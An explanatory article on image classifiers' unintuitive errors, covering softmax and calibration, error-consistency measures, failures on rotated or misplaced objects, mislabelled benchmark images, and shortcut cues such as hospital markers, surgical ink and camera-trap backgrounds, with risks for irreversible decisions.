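# Unintuitive failures of image classifiers and their risks in irreversible decisions

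## What is an image classifier, and which of its errors count as unintuitive?

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns an image one label from a fixed set, such as "cat", "dog" or "truck". Photo libraries use classifiers to sort pictures, medical researchers test them on skin lesions and tissue samples, and wildlife agencies use them to tell species apart. On several standard tests, the best classifiers match or beat people. But they still make some mistakes that no person looking at the same picture would make, often with a score close to certainty. Such a mistake is a minor annoyance in a photo album, but when the label triggers a dose of poison or a police response, it may cause harm before anyone looks at the picture.

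### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives a digital image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has three brightness values per pixel (red, green and blue), or 150,528 numbers in total. Nearly all classifiers today are neural networks, which pass these numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic to produce one raw score for each label. Millions of adjustable numbers in the network, called weights, determine those scores.

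To train the network, engineers run it on images that people have already labelled, and an optimisation procedure changes the weights a little at a time so that the correct labels score higher. The usual formal aim is to find the classifier with the smallest average loss over the training images, where the loss is a number for how bad a single answer is (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023, *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*).

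Raw scores can be of any size, positive or negative. The softmax formula turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. With n labels and raw scores z₁ to zₙ, the final score of label i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose the raw scores for one picture are 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "truck". The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The classifier outputs the label with the highest of these values, "cat", and that value, 0.867, is its confidence.

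A confidence of 0.867 amounts to an 87% chance that the picture shows a cat only if the classifier is well calibrated, that is, if its label is right on about 87% of all the images that get a confidence near 0.87, and likewise at every other level. The formula doesn't guarantee this, so engineers have to check it against real results. Softmax also depends only on the differences between raw scores, so raw scores of −6, −8 and −10, which might mean that the picture resembles none of the three things, give the same 0.867 for "cat". The softmax outputs must add up to 1 whatever the picture shows, and unless the engineers added a label for "none of these", the classifier will label a photograph of a toaster as a cat, a dog or a truck.

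Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is the negative logarithm of the score that the correct label received. If the picture above really shows a dog, the loss is −ln(0.117), or about 2.14. It would still be 2.14 if the 0.867 had gone to "truck" instead of "cat". In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) consider this the core of the problem with bizarre errors, because training penalises a wrong answer without regard to whether it was a sensible one.

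### What test accuracy measures

A classifier's test accuracy is the share of images it labels correctly from a labelled set that engineers held out of training. Liu and colleagues, for instance, trained thirteen classifiers on 40,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten labels, and tested them on another 10,000. Their test accuracy ranged from 84.5% to 90%. Human annotators scored about 82% on such photographs, lower than every classifier, and tended to make different kinds of errors. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) report in *When does dough become a bagel?* that the largest models had passed 90% on ImageNet, a harder collection with 1,000 labels.

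These are real achievements, but the held-out images come from the same source as the training images. *ImageNet-X* (2023), which annotated how ImageNet pictures differ in features such as pose and background, found that the training and validation images vary in similar ways. A high validation score is therefore good evidence that a classifier will do well on similar pictures, but much weaker evidence that it will do well on pictures from a trail camera at night.

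Accuracy is also an average. *The Limitations of Data, ML & Us* (Baeza-Yates, 2026), a set of lecture slides, gives a small example. If there are two easy images for each hard one, a classifier with 83% accuracy may be right on every easy image and on only half of the hard ones. A buyer who sees only the 83% cannot tell this classifier from one that is wrong equally often on easy and hard images.

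### Detectors and vision-language models

An object detector, a related kind of program, looks for objects within a picture and returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a score. The list may be empty or have many entries. Most alarm systems need a detector because they have to check for a weapon anywhere in the frame. The operator picks a threshold, the score above which the system reports a box. Because a detector has to label what it finds, it can make the same kinds of errors as a classifier, and it can also fail to draw a box around an object.

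A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. A user can ask it what an animal is doing or how many legs it has, and the answer doesn't have to come from a fixed list. The model can act as a classifier if the user lists the labels in the question, but its answer usually doesn't include a score for each label.

### False alarms, misses and unfamiliar images

A system that looks for one particular thing can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is when it reports a target that is not there, as when a school's security system mistook a pupil's bag of crisps for a gun. A miss is when it fails to report a target that is there, as when it labels a melanoma a harmless mole. Lowering the threshold for reporting a target reduces misses but increases false alarms, so more melanomas are caught but more healthy people are sent for a biopsy.

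A classifier's total errors can fall even as one kind of error rises. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates tested a skin-lesion classifier on 1,512 images and found that it labelled 153 benign lesions malignant (false alarms) and 67 malignant ones benign (misses). They then added a second program that looks for likely errors and changes the label. Total errors fell by 34.1%, from 220 to 145, which the paper presents as a reduction in dangerous errors. But all of the improvement came from false alarms, which fell to 75, while misses rose slightly, to 70. The percentage alone can't show whether patients are safer, because that depends on what happens after each kind of error.

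Distribution shift is a difference between the images a classifier learned from and those it gets in use. *Planning for Mistakes*, a text on machine learning in practice, describes detectors that label dogs in snow as wolves and fail to identify cows on a beach, because the training pictures usually showed certain animals against certain backgrounds.

An out-of-distribution input is an image of a kind absent from the training data, like the toaster above. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) points out that this definition refers to the machine's training set, and that people have nothing comparable because they learn to see over a lifetime of varied experience. So an image can be far outside a classifier's training data and still be easy for a person to recognize.

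An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a classifier err, while people can still see what it shows. The alteration can be as small as one pixel.

### Errors that people would not make

Ricardo Baeza-Yates and Marina Estévez-Almenzar introduced the notion of "non-human errors" in a 2022 workshop paper. In a keynote at the programmers' conference PyCon DE, *Ten Key Questions that a Company Should Ask to have Responsible AI*, Baeza-Yates described them as errors that people don't make. The keynote's example was the Uber test car that in 2018 killed a woman crossing an Arizona road at night with a bicycle. Baeza-Yates argued that any sober driver would have recognised what was in the road.

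One way to count unintuitive errors is to have a classifier identify pet breeds and count how often it confuses cats with dogs. A person may well mistake a Siberian husky for a malamute, but will hardly ever mistake a dog for a cat. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates trained a classifier on 37 breeds, 12 of cats and 25 of dogs, and tested it on 18,500 pictures from the web. It got 4,280 wrong, and in 1,843 of these (43%) it chose a breed of the wrong species. According to Baeza-Yates's slides, only 8 of the 241 errors in the 2022 work, which also used 37 breeds, were non-human. The two figures come from different tests, and accuracy was far higher in the earlier one (93% against 77%), so they don't measure a trend. They do suggest that the share of unintuitive errors can vary even when the task is the same.

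The 43% is even more surprising when compared with random guessing. A random choice among the 36 wrong breeds would label a dog as a cat a third of the time, since 12 of those breeds are cats. The classifier did so in 995 of its 2,782 errors on dog pictures, or 36%, so these errors got the species right no more often than random wrong answers would. It did somewhat better on cat pictures, where 57% of its errors named a dog breed, compared with 69% for random wrong answers. Some of these cases may be web pictures with the wrong label, which would make the classifier look worse than it is.

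The species rule works for pets but less well elsewhere. For skin lesions, the same paper counts every confusion of benign with malignant as "non-human", though it concedes that people make some of these errors too. In medicine, the rule picks out harmful errors, which are not necessarily strange, since doctors can also miss a melanoma, and it's possible for a classifier to make an absurd error that harms nobody.

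An unintuitive failure is an error that people viewing the same image would not make and would not expect. These two conditions are best kept separate. Researchers can test the first by showing the image to people, while the second concerns what users believe about the system. Google PAIR, a Google group that publishes design guidance for AI products, notes that what users regard as an error depends on their expectations. Someone who has watched a program tell a Birman from a Ragdoll will assume that it can tell either cat from a beagle, because a person who can do the first can also do the second.

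The definition also has to specify which people are meant and how long they look at the image. A dog breeder will not mistake a husky for a malamute, and a picture that is easy with time to study it may be hard after a fifth of a second, the time observers get in some laboratory comparisons. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) questions whether there is a single "human accuracy". The usual figure for human error on ImageNet is 5.1%, yet a more careful later study found that only models from 2020 matched the best human labeller. The definition is clearest for images that nearly everybody agrees on at a glance, and these include most of the troubling cases.

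People sometimes make absurd mistakes too, but Baeza-Yates argues that human errors are noisy while AI errors are systematic. If a classifier misreads a picture, every camera running that classifier will misread it in the same way, whereas two tired guards rarely would.

### Error consistency

Counting a particular kind of error, such as cats labelled as dogs, requires someone to decide in advance which errors are strange. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposed a measure called error consistency that does not require that decision. It is the extent to which two observers, human or machine, err on the same images more often than would be expected from their accuracies alone.

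Both observers label the same set of images, and the researcher records only whether each answer is right or wrong. Observed agreement is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. Some agreement would arise by luck. If the observers have accuracies p and q and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

chance agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Error consistency is then Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists have long used to compare two people's ratings:

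κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Take two observers who are each right on 90% of 1,000 images, so that each makes 100 errors. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An observed agreement of 0.82 therefore gives a kappa of 0, however impressive 82% may sound. An observed agreement of 0.90 gives 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. The number of shared errors makes the scale easier to read:

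| Images both get wrong | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1 |

All four pairs of observers have the same accuracy. If one observer in the third row is a person and the other a classifier, the person got 50 images right that the classifier got wrong. These are the images to check for unintuitive failures. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, proved that when accuracies are equal, kappa is the share of answers that one observer would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce that much agreement. *LAION-C* (2025), a test with images unlike those in ordinary training sets, reported kappa values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people compared with machines.

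Kappa is undefined when both observers are perfect and zero when exactly one is. It also cannot be high when the observers' accuracies differ greatly. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, kappa can be at most about 0.29, even if the weaker observer misses every image the stronger one misses. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing images that people get right half the time, because the copying interpretation then holds whatever the classifier's accuracy. They also found kappa noisy. With 400 images, its margin of uncertainty can span 0.2, about as much as the reported gap between people and machines. They think that gap is probably real, but their tests did not confirm many of the reported differences between models.

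If a person mistakes a blurred cat for a dog and the classifier mistakes it for a truck, kappa counts them as agreeing because both are wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore add a stricter measure of how often two observers who are both wrong choose the same wrong label. Neither measure accounts for the consequences of an error.

### Irreversible decisions

A decision is irreversible if the harm from getting it wrong can't be undone, or can be undone only with great effort or expense. Whether a decision is irreversible depends on the action that follows the classifier's label. The same misidentification of an animal does trivial harm if it puts a photograph in the wrong folder, but permanent harm if it triggers the release of poison.

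Most real cases fall between these. *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition* describes the case of Robert Williams, whom US police wrongfully arrested in January 2020 after a face recognition program produced a false match. Police can release a prisoner and a court can award damages, but the prisoner does not get back the time spent in custody. An unnecessary biopsy leaves a scar. A missed melanoma may do little harm if another doctor finds it next month, but it may be fatal if nobody looks again for two years. How irreversible a decision is thus depends on how much of the harm someone can repair, how difficult or expensive the repair is, and how long it remains possible.

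The design of the system around the classifier can change all of these. In the PyCon DE keynote, Baeza-Yates compared two lifts with the same failure rate. One has a notice that it works 99% of the time, and Baeza-Yates would not get in. The other has a notice that it fails 1% of the time and stops when it fails, which makes it fit to ride.

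## Which ordinary images do classifiers get wrong and people get right?

Classifiers can misread pictures that nobody has tampered with. In the late 2010s, researchers showed this with several sets of test images that had odd camera angles, unlikely surroundings or poor image quality. The classifiers of the time did badly on many pictures that most people find easy. Newer models have recovered much of the lost accuracy, but they still get some plain pictures wrong, and their errors still differ from people's.

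### Familiar objects in unusual poses

A classifier that easily recognizes a school bus from the front may fail when the bus is overturned. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Strike (with) a Pose*, using 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, all belonging to ImageNet classes. They rendered each object at random positions and angles and gave the images to Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier. For the median object, 3.09% of the labels were correct. The classifier correctly labeled a fire truck in its usual pose with a confidence of 0.99, but in other poses it labeled the truck a school bus or a fireboat, each with a confidence of 0.98.

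Inception-v3 correctly labelled 83% of the artificial pictures from common viewpoints, compared with 77% of real ImageNet photographs, so its errors were not due to the pictures being artificial. Turning an object by as little as 8 degrees could make a correct label wrong. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different collection of images, also failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong.

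Still, classifiers would do better in most real settings than the 3% figure suggests. Random placement put many objects far from the camera, where they look small, and most of the correct answers came from close views. Alcorn and colleagues did not report how people would do on the same pictures. Wrong answers also tended to have lower confidence than right ones (a median of 0.21 against 0.41), although errors with a confidence of 0.7 or more occurred across the whole range of poses.

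In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested people and vision networks on rendered images of 51 kinds of object, upright and rotated. Each image came with two possible labels, so guessing would score 50%. People with unlimited viewing time were right on 98.9% of the rotated objects. Five strong networks averaged 99.6% on upright objects but 67.1% on rotated ones.

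Nearly half of the rotated pictures were chosen because another network, EfficientNet, had got them wrong, which biases the test against networks in general. But on the rest, which EfficientNet had got right, the five networks still averaged 80%, while people were almost perfect.

People needed time to recognise rotated objects well. They took two seconds on average, and when the picture vanished after 40 milliseconds, their accuracy fell to 69.8%, about the same as the networks'. Even then, people and networks made different errors. The networks labelled a rotated stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people still saw a stretcher. With so little time, people had more trouble with a jellyfish, whose outline resembles a lampshade, but the networks identified it from the pattern on its body.

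It is hard to fix these errors by training on more poses. When Alcorn and colleagues added poses of their 30 objects that the classifier had misread to the training data, it did not get much better at recognizing other objects of the same classes. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) points out that engineers would have to collect a very large number of such pictures to make a difference, since one of the best networks had learned from 300 million images.

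Ollikka and colleagues also tested vision-language models, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did about as well as people on the rotated objects, scoring 97.7%. GPT-4o scored 84.8%, and Claude 3 Opus scored 45.8%, which is below chance. All of these models are old by now. It isn't clear why Gemini did so well. It may process images differently, or its training data may have included more odd views.

### Household objects in the wrong place

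People who put photographs online usually choose a good angle and a sensible setting, so a collection like ImageNet has plenty of upright chairs and few that lie on their side in a bathroom. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) tried to remove this bias by paying nearly 6,000 people to photograph objects in their own homes. For each photograph, an app randomly chose one of four rooms, one of 50 rotations of the object and one of three camera viewpoints. The team checked every picture by hand and kept 50,000, covering 313 kinds of object.

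ImageNet has labels for 113 of the kinds of object in ObjectNet. On those, six leading classifiers from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than they did on ImageNet pictures of the same things. ResNet-152 was right on 29%. Its accuracy varied by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 points between rotations and 15 points between viewpoints. On photographs with only the favourable rooms, rotations and viewpoints, accuracy mostly returned to its usual level. Extra training on ObjectNet photographs helped less than extra training does on most other collections. ResNet-152 rose to 45% with 16 photographs of each kind and to 50% with 64.

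*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) argues that the drop could be due to clutter, because these classifiers had learned from pictures of single objects, while a photograph taken in a kitchen may show several. This is a fair criticism of the headline figure, but it doesn't explain the effect of rotation very well, because turning a teapot on its side adds nothing to the scene.

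In a preliminary test, seven people reached about 95% accuracy on ObjectNet. Their accuracy is only roughly comparable to a classifier's, because they had to say which objects were present, while a classifier has to pick the one label counted as correct.

Rosenfeld and colleagues (2018) went further and pasted misplaced objects into photographs, such as an elephant into a living room. Object detectors could miss or mislabel the pasted object, and its presence could also change the labels of other things in the scene. Unlike the other pictures here, these are edited, but the edits are easy to see. The work was a demonstration, not a benchmark, so it doesn't track how newer models score.

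### Hard photographs, bad image quality and current scores

ImageNet-A is a test set of natural photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong. It has 7,500 images from 200 of ImageNet's classes, according to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026). According to Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, its makers kept web images that the classifiers got wrong in ten different crops, and annotators then picked out clear pictures of a single object. Because of this selection, a low score on ImageNet-A does not measure how often a classifier will fail on photographs in general. The set is more useful for checking whether newer models fail on the same pictures.

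ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, degrades ordinary ImageNet pictures with effects such as blur, noise and simulated weather. Of these tests, it is the closest to what an outdoor camera records in bad weather at night.

*DINOv3* (2025), which introduced a large vision network trained on images without labels, compared it with other leading networks on all three collections. Each network kept its weights, and only a final layer was trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures. PEcore, a network that had learned from images paired with text, did best on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. These are large improvements over the early results:

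| Test | Earlier classifiers | Best later result | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated objects, two choices | 67.1% (average of five networks) | 97.7% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 98.9% |
| ObjectNet | 29% (ResNet-152) | 80.2% (PEcore) | about 95% |
| ImageNet-A | near 0% (ResNet-50, by design) | 89.0% (PEcore) | – |

On ImageNet-C, DINOv3 itself had the best result, with an error score of 19.6 (lower is better), compared with 24.1 for its predecessor DINOv2.

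These averages don't show how much networks with similar ImageNet scores can differ on other tests. Two other networks in the same comparison, Franca and Web-DINO, scored 84.8% and 85.9% on ImageNet, but 56.5% and 71.6% on ImageNet-A, and 54.5% and 69.7% on ObjectNet.

### How many of these errors are really wrong labels?

A classifier is also marked wrong when its answer is right but the official label is wrong. Many other pictures are ambiguous. In a photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, any of the three might be a reasonable answer, but ImageNet accepts only one. Vasudevan and colleagues examined the errors that top models still made on ImageNet and concluded that roughly half were not real mistakes.

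In a later, larger study, Guo ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. All 66 misclassified 1,892 of them. People had already relabelled the validation images in two separate projects, and by the more thorough of the two, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Of the 1,892 images, among those for which the relabelling gave a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label and another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects.

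Only 204 of the hard images (11%) showed a single, correctly labeled object that none of the 66 classifiers could name. These images make up about 0.4% of the whole set.

A better classifier gets more of the correctly labelled pictures right, but its answers still won't match the wrong labels, so wrong labels make up a larger share of the pictures it fails on. Each time a stricter filter halved the number of remaining pictures, the share of wrong labels among them rose by a factor of about 1.4. Anyone who gathers pictures that all current models fail on will therefore also gather many wrong labels.

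The 0.4% figure counts only images that all 66 classifiers get wrong. A user normally relies on one classifier, which can make real errors on more images than that. A single ResNet-50 got about a quarter of the images wrong, and 28% of those had wrong labels. The other 72% had correct labels, but some showed several objects, and the classifier may have named a different one from the label.

Guo also ran a check that avoids most of these doubts. It started with 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, and kept the 444 on which both relabelling projects agreed that the labelled object was the only one present. On these, 36 other models, many trained on far more data, were wrong 56% of the time. The images were chosen for being hard, so this doesn't estimate how often classifiers fail in general, but it does show that some failures remain after the labels are checked and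 recur in models that weren't used to choose the images.

Label errors matter less for the original ImageNet-A result. One annotator, who could not see the models' answers, checked 200 sampled pictures and found 60 too unclear to judge, so some of ImageNet-A may be hard for people as well. The annotator found wrong labels on 10% of the rest, about the same rate as in ImageNet as a whole. Errors at that rate can't explain why ResNet-50 fails on nearly all of ImageNet-A, but they could explain much of the 11% that PEcore still gets wrong.

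### How human and machine errors differ today

When people and classifiers label the same images, wrong official labels are unlikely to explain the differences researchers find between them. If an official label is wrong and both give the true answer, both are marked wrong, which makes their errors look more alike.

How hard a picture is for people predicts how hard it is for classifiers much better than the reverse. Liu and colleagues found that small CIFAR-10 photographs that took people longer to label, or on which people disagreed, were harder for classifiers too. But human accuracy hardly changed with the classifiers' confidence. On a fitted line, as confidence rose from 0 to 1, the classifiers' accuracy rose by 1.00 and people's by only 0.11. People were less accurate than the classifiers overall, but more accurate on the pictures where the classifiers were least confident. The classifiers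 also continued to resemble one another when the researchers trained them on labels from different people or changed the type of network.

Comparisons on degraded pictures face an extra problem, because there is no obvious way to say how much blur is as bad as a given loss of contrast. Xu and colleagues solved this by measuring every distortion by its effect on people. They convert accuracy p into its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1, and then compute

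score = (mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on clean images) / standard deviation on clean images

Suppose people classify 95% of clean pictures and 70% of blurred ones correctly, which gives logits of 2.94 and 0.85, and the standard deviation is 0.5. The score is then (0.85 − 2.94) / 0.5, or about −4.2. A loss of contrast with the same score is as hard for people as the blur.

They applied this to 65 combinations of distortion and strength. The scores fell into four groups, ranging from distortions with hardly any effect to ones so severe that people could only guess. The researchers left the last group out when they ranked the models. In the two middle groups, people's errors matched each other's more closely than any model's errors matched people's. Vision-language models came closest overall. Convolutional networks, an older design that builds up an image from small neighbouring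 patches, were fairly human-like under mild distortion, but their error consistency with people fell almost to zero under strong blur or noise.

A classifier may therefore fail in familiar ways on slightly degraded pictures and in quite different ways on worse ones. The study is limited because its models are older and people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, as Ollikka and colleagues note of the original experiments. The human errors are therefore those people make at a quick glance.

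Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, compared how often people and neural networks confuse two categories more in one direction than the other. For example, a classifier may often label bears as dogs but rarely label dogs as bears. On the same distorted pictures, people showed some imbalance in 71% of the 120 pairs among 16 categories, and networks in 54%. But where an imbalance existed, it was over three times as large in the networks (0.141 on average, against 0.042). A large share of the networks' errors went to a few labels, while people's confusions were spread thinly over many pairs.

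Fifteen more modern networks showed the same pattern, including several that rank as the most human-like on standard tests of error consistency. Training on distorted pictures made the imbalances smaller, in some cases smaller than people's, but did not spread them over as many pairs.

The wrong labels that classifiers chose most often also changed from one distortion to another, much more than they did for people. A camera meant to react only to foxes will react wrongly if it mislabels other animals as "fox" rather than, say, "rabbit", and a test on blurred pictures may not show which mistake it will tend to make in snow.

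## How do classifiers come to rely on the wrong cue?

Many unintuitive failures come from shortcuts, which are cues, such as the grass under a cow, that predict the label in the training data but have no lasting connection with the object. A classifier that relies on a shortcut can do well on a standard test because the test images usually contain the same cue. It fails when the cue is missing or appears with a different object.

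### Why training rewards shortcuts

The training loss depends only on the score of the correct label, not on which part of the image produced it. If grass helps to raise the score for "cow" on pictures of cows, training strengthens the weights that respond to grass, just as it strengthens those that respond to horns.

Suppose engineers train a classifier on 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels. In these photographs, 475 cows stand on grass and 25 on sand, while 475 camels stand on sand and 25 on grass. The background alone therefore identifies the animal correctly in 95% of the images, and it is easy to learn because grass and sand differ in colour. Shape is harder to learn because an animal can face any direction or stand half behind a bush. Suppose the classifier learns to identify the animal correctly from its shape in only 90% of images, whatever the background.

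Before training, the classifier gives both labels a score of 0.5, so the loss is −ln(0.5), or 0.69. The table gives the lowest average loss possible with each cue. It also gives the accuracy on new pictures from the same source and on pictures from a place where both animals are equally likely to stand on grass or sand.

| Cue used | Lowest loss | Accuracy, same source | Accuracy, new place |
|---|---|---|---|
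| Shape only | 0.33 | 90% | 90% |
| Background only | 0.20 | 95% | 50% |
| Both | 0.12 | 95% | 50% |

Training pushes the network to use both cues, since that gives the lowest loss. But the background favours its label by 19 to 1 (95% against 5%), and shape favours its label by only 9 to 1. If a cow stands on sand and the network reads its shape correctly, the combined odds are still 19 to 9 for "camel", a confidence of 0.68. Shape never outweighs the background, so this classifier gives the same labels as one that ignores shape, though with different confidence.

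Which cue the network learns first also matters. In a simple network of this kind, each training step strengthens a useful cue in proportion to the average score that still goes to the wrong label. That average starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095 once the network has learned the background, so each step then strengthens the shape cue only about a fifth as much as at the start. If shape takes much longer to learn than the background, engineers may stop training before the network has learned much about it.

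*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives an example with cows. Clarifai, a commercial service, labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a photograph of cows on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

### Chest X-rays and the hospital they came from

Medical image classifiers can rely on cues that reveal which hospital an image came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. In this dataset, anything in an image that reveals the hospital therefore helps predict the pneumonia label.

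The study measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random image with the disease a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images but 20% of the others, so a rule that ranked Mount Sinai's images above the NIH's, without using their contents, had an AUC of 0.861.

A classifier trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from the NIH alone. Classifiers trained at only one of the hospitals did about as well there (0.802 and 0.750). Knowing which hospital an image came from doesn't help within a single hospital, so the high combined score came largely from telling the hospitals apart. The classifier trained on both scored 0.815 in a third hospital system, in Indiana.

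A separate network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays, but this does not prove that the pneumonia classifier used that information. Zech and colleagues found better evidence by drawing sets of 20,000 patients, always with pneumonia in 5% overall, and varying only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC was 0.899 at the same hospitals but 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so its figures are rough, but all four unbalanced sets gave a lower AUC there than the balanced one.

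Some cues were easy to see once someone looked. Technicians put a metal token in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between hospitals. But cutting out the token would not have hidden the hospital, because on average nearly three quarters of the regions in an NIH image could each identify it on its own. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without a single error. The researchers later noticed that the two used scanners from different makers and that the hospital stored the emergency images with inverted colours.

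### COVID-19 classifiers and side markers

Shortcuts are hardest to avoid when all the images with a disease come from one source and all the images without it come from another. Several COVID-19 classifiers from 2020 learned from collections like this. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt one of these classifiers, training it on 408 X-rays with COVID-19 from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 without it from a single US hospital. The classifier did well on new images from these sources but lost half of its predictive performance on images from Spain.

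A classifier trained on the Spanish images also did poorly on images from other sources, even though its positive and negative images came from the same region. The positive images came from several hospitals and the negative ones from a single hospital, and the two sets were taken in different years. These differences may have been enough to produce shortcuts. Simpler networks had the same problem.

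DeGrave and colleagues tested one suspected cue by swapping the side markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The classifier's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the first image and rose by a factor of about a million for the second. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds as much in the first image, and only four raised them as much in the second. These figures come from a single pair of images, so they don't show how large the effect usually is.

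Testing at a new hospital can reveal many shortcuts, but not all. In both of DeGrave and colleagues' collections, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images, so a classifier that relied on position would keep some of its accuracy when moved from one collection to the other. Zech and colleagues describe a similar problem with collapsed lungs. Doctors treat these with a chest tube, so tubes often appear in X-rays labelled "collapsed lung". A classifier that relies on the tube could do well at every hospital yet miss untreated patients.

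### Ink and scale bars beside skin lesions

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before surgery. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested a classifier approved as a medical device in Europe on 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, each photographed with and without such ink. Because the same lesions appeared in both sets of pictures, differences between patients can't explain any difference in the classifier's results between the two sets.

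| Images | False alarms (of 107 moles) | Misses (of 23 melanomas) |
|---|---|---|
| No ink | 17 | 1 |
| Ink | 58 | 0 |
| Ink cropped out | 3 | 0 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms. Winkler and colleagues suspect that many melanomas in the training images had ink beside them, but they did not confirm this. The classifier had also learned something about the lesions themselves, since it caught 22 of the 23 melanomas when there was no ink. Cropping out the ink reduced false alarms to below the level for the clean images, so something else in the surrounding skin, or the larger size of the lesion in the frame, must have played a part.

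Scale bars, which some cameras add to show the size of a lesion, can have a similar effect. In a later study by Winkler's team, four kinds of scale bar caused so many false alarms that the classifier correctly labelled only 0% to 43.9% of harmless moles.

### Wild animals at new camera sites

Camera traps are fixed cameras that take a picture when they sense heat or movement. Each camera's background hardly changes, and some species visit one site more often than another, so the background can help a classifier guess the animal.

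Beery and colleagues measured the effect with 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier to distinguish 15 kinds of animal using images from ten of the sites, then tested it on images taken at those sites on other days and on images from nine new sites. It misclassified 19.1% of the images from familiar sites and 41.0% of those from new ones, even though both groups of sites were in the same region and had a similar overall mix of species.

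The researchers then cropped the pictures to a box around each animal, which removed most of the background. The error rate fell to 8.1% at familiar sites and 19.6% at new ones. This removed more than half of the errors, but the classifier was still more than twice as likely to be wrong at a new site. Some background remains inside the box, and sites also differ in lighting, camera type and viewing angle.

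When a classifier is used in a new region, the images include species that were not in its training data. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy can fall "catastrophically" as a result. They recommend using a general detector to find the animals and training a new classifier on a small set of labelled local images. An agency that follows this advice has to label some images from each new region before it can trust the results.

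### Confident labels from a few scattered pixels

A shortcut can also be a pattern that means nothing to people. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the pixels a classifier relies on most. They blanked out one pixel at a time, always the one whose removal lowered the classifier's confidence least, until 5% of the pixels were left, about 51 of the 1,024 in a CIFAR-10 photograph.

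Three classifiers still labelled 92% to 95% of these remnants correctly, about as many as with the full pictures, and with slightly higher average confidence. Four people were right 19.2% of the time on the same task, compared with 10% for guessing. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, which means that a classifier labels an image with high confidence based on parts where people see nothing meaningful. Unlike in an adversarial example, the only altered pixels in a remnant are the blanked ones.

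They also found that an ImageNet classifier kept a confidence of at least 0.9 in "pizza" using pixels mostly from the plate and table, and in "traffic light" using pixels from the sky.

It's less clear how much information about the label these pixels contain. A second network with the same design and training data correctly classified only 25.8% of the first one's remnants, which suggests that equally accurate classifiers can rely on different cues. Carter and colleagues also trained new networks only on remnants, and these correctly classified 92% to 95% of the remnants of test images. The researchers take this as proof that the pixels contain real statistical patterns. But the method chose the pixels using the first classifier's answer, so the arrangement of the blanks may reveal the label. Training new networks on a random 5% of pixels avoids this problem, and these networks correctly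 classified 50% to 54% of the images, about five times the rate expected from guessing.

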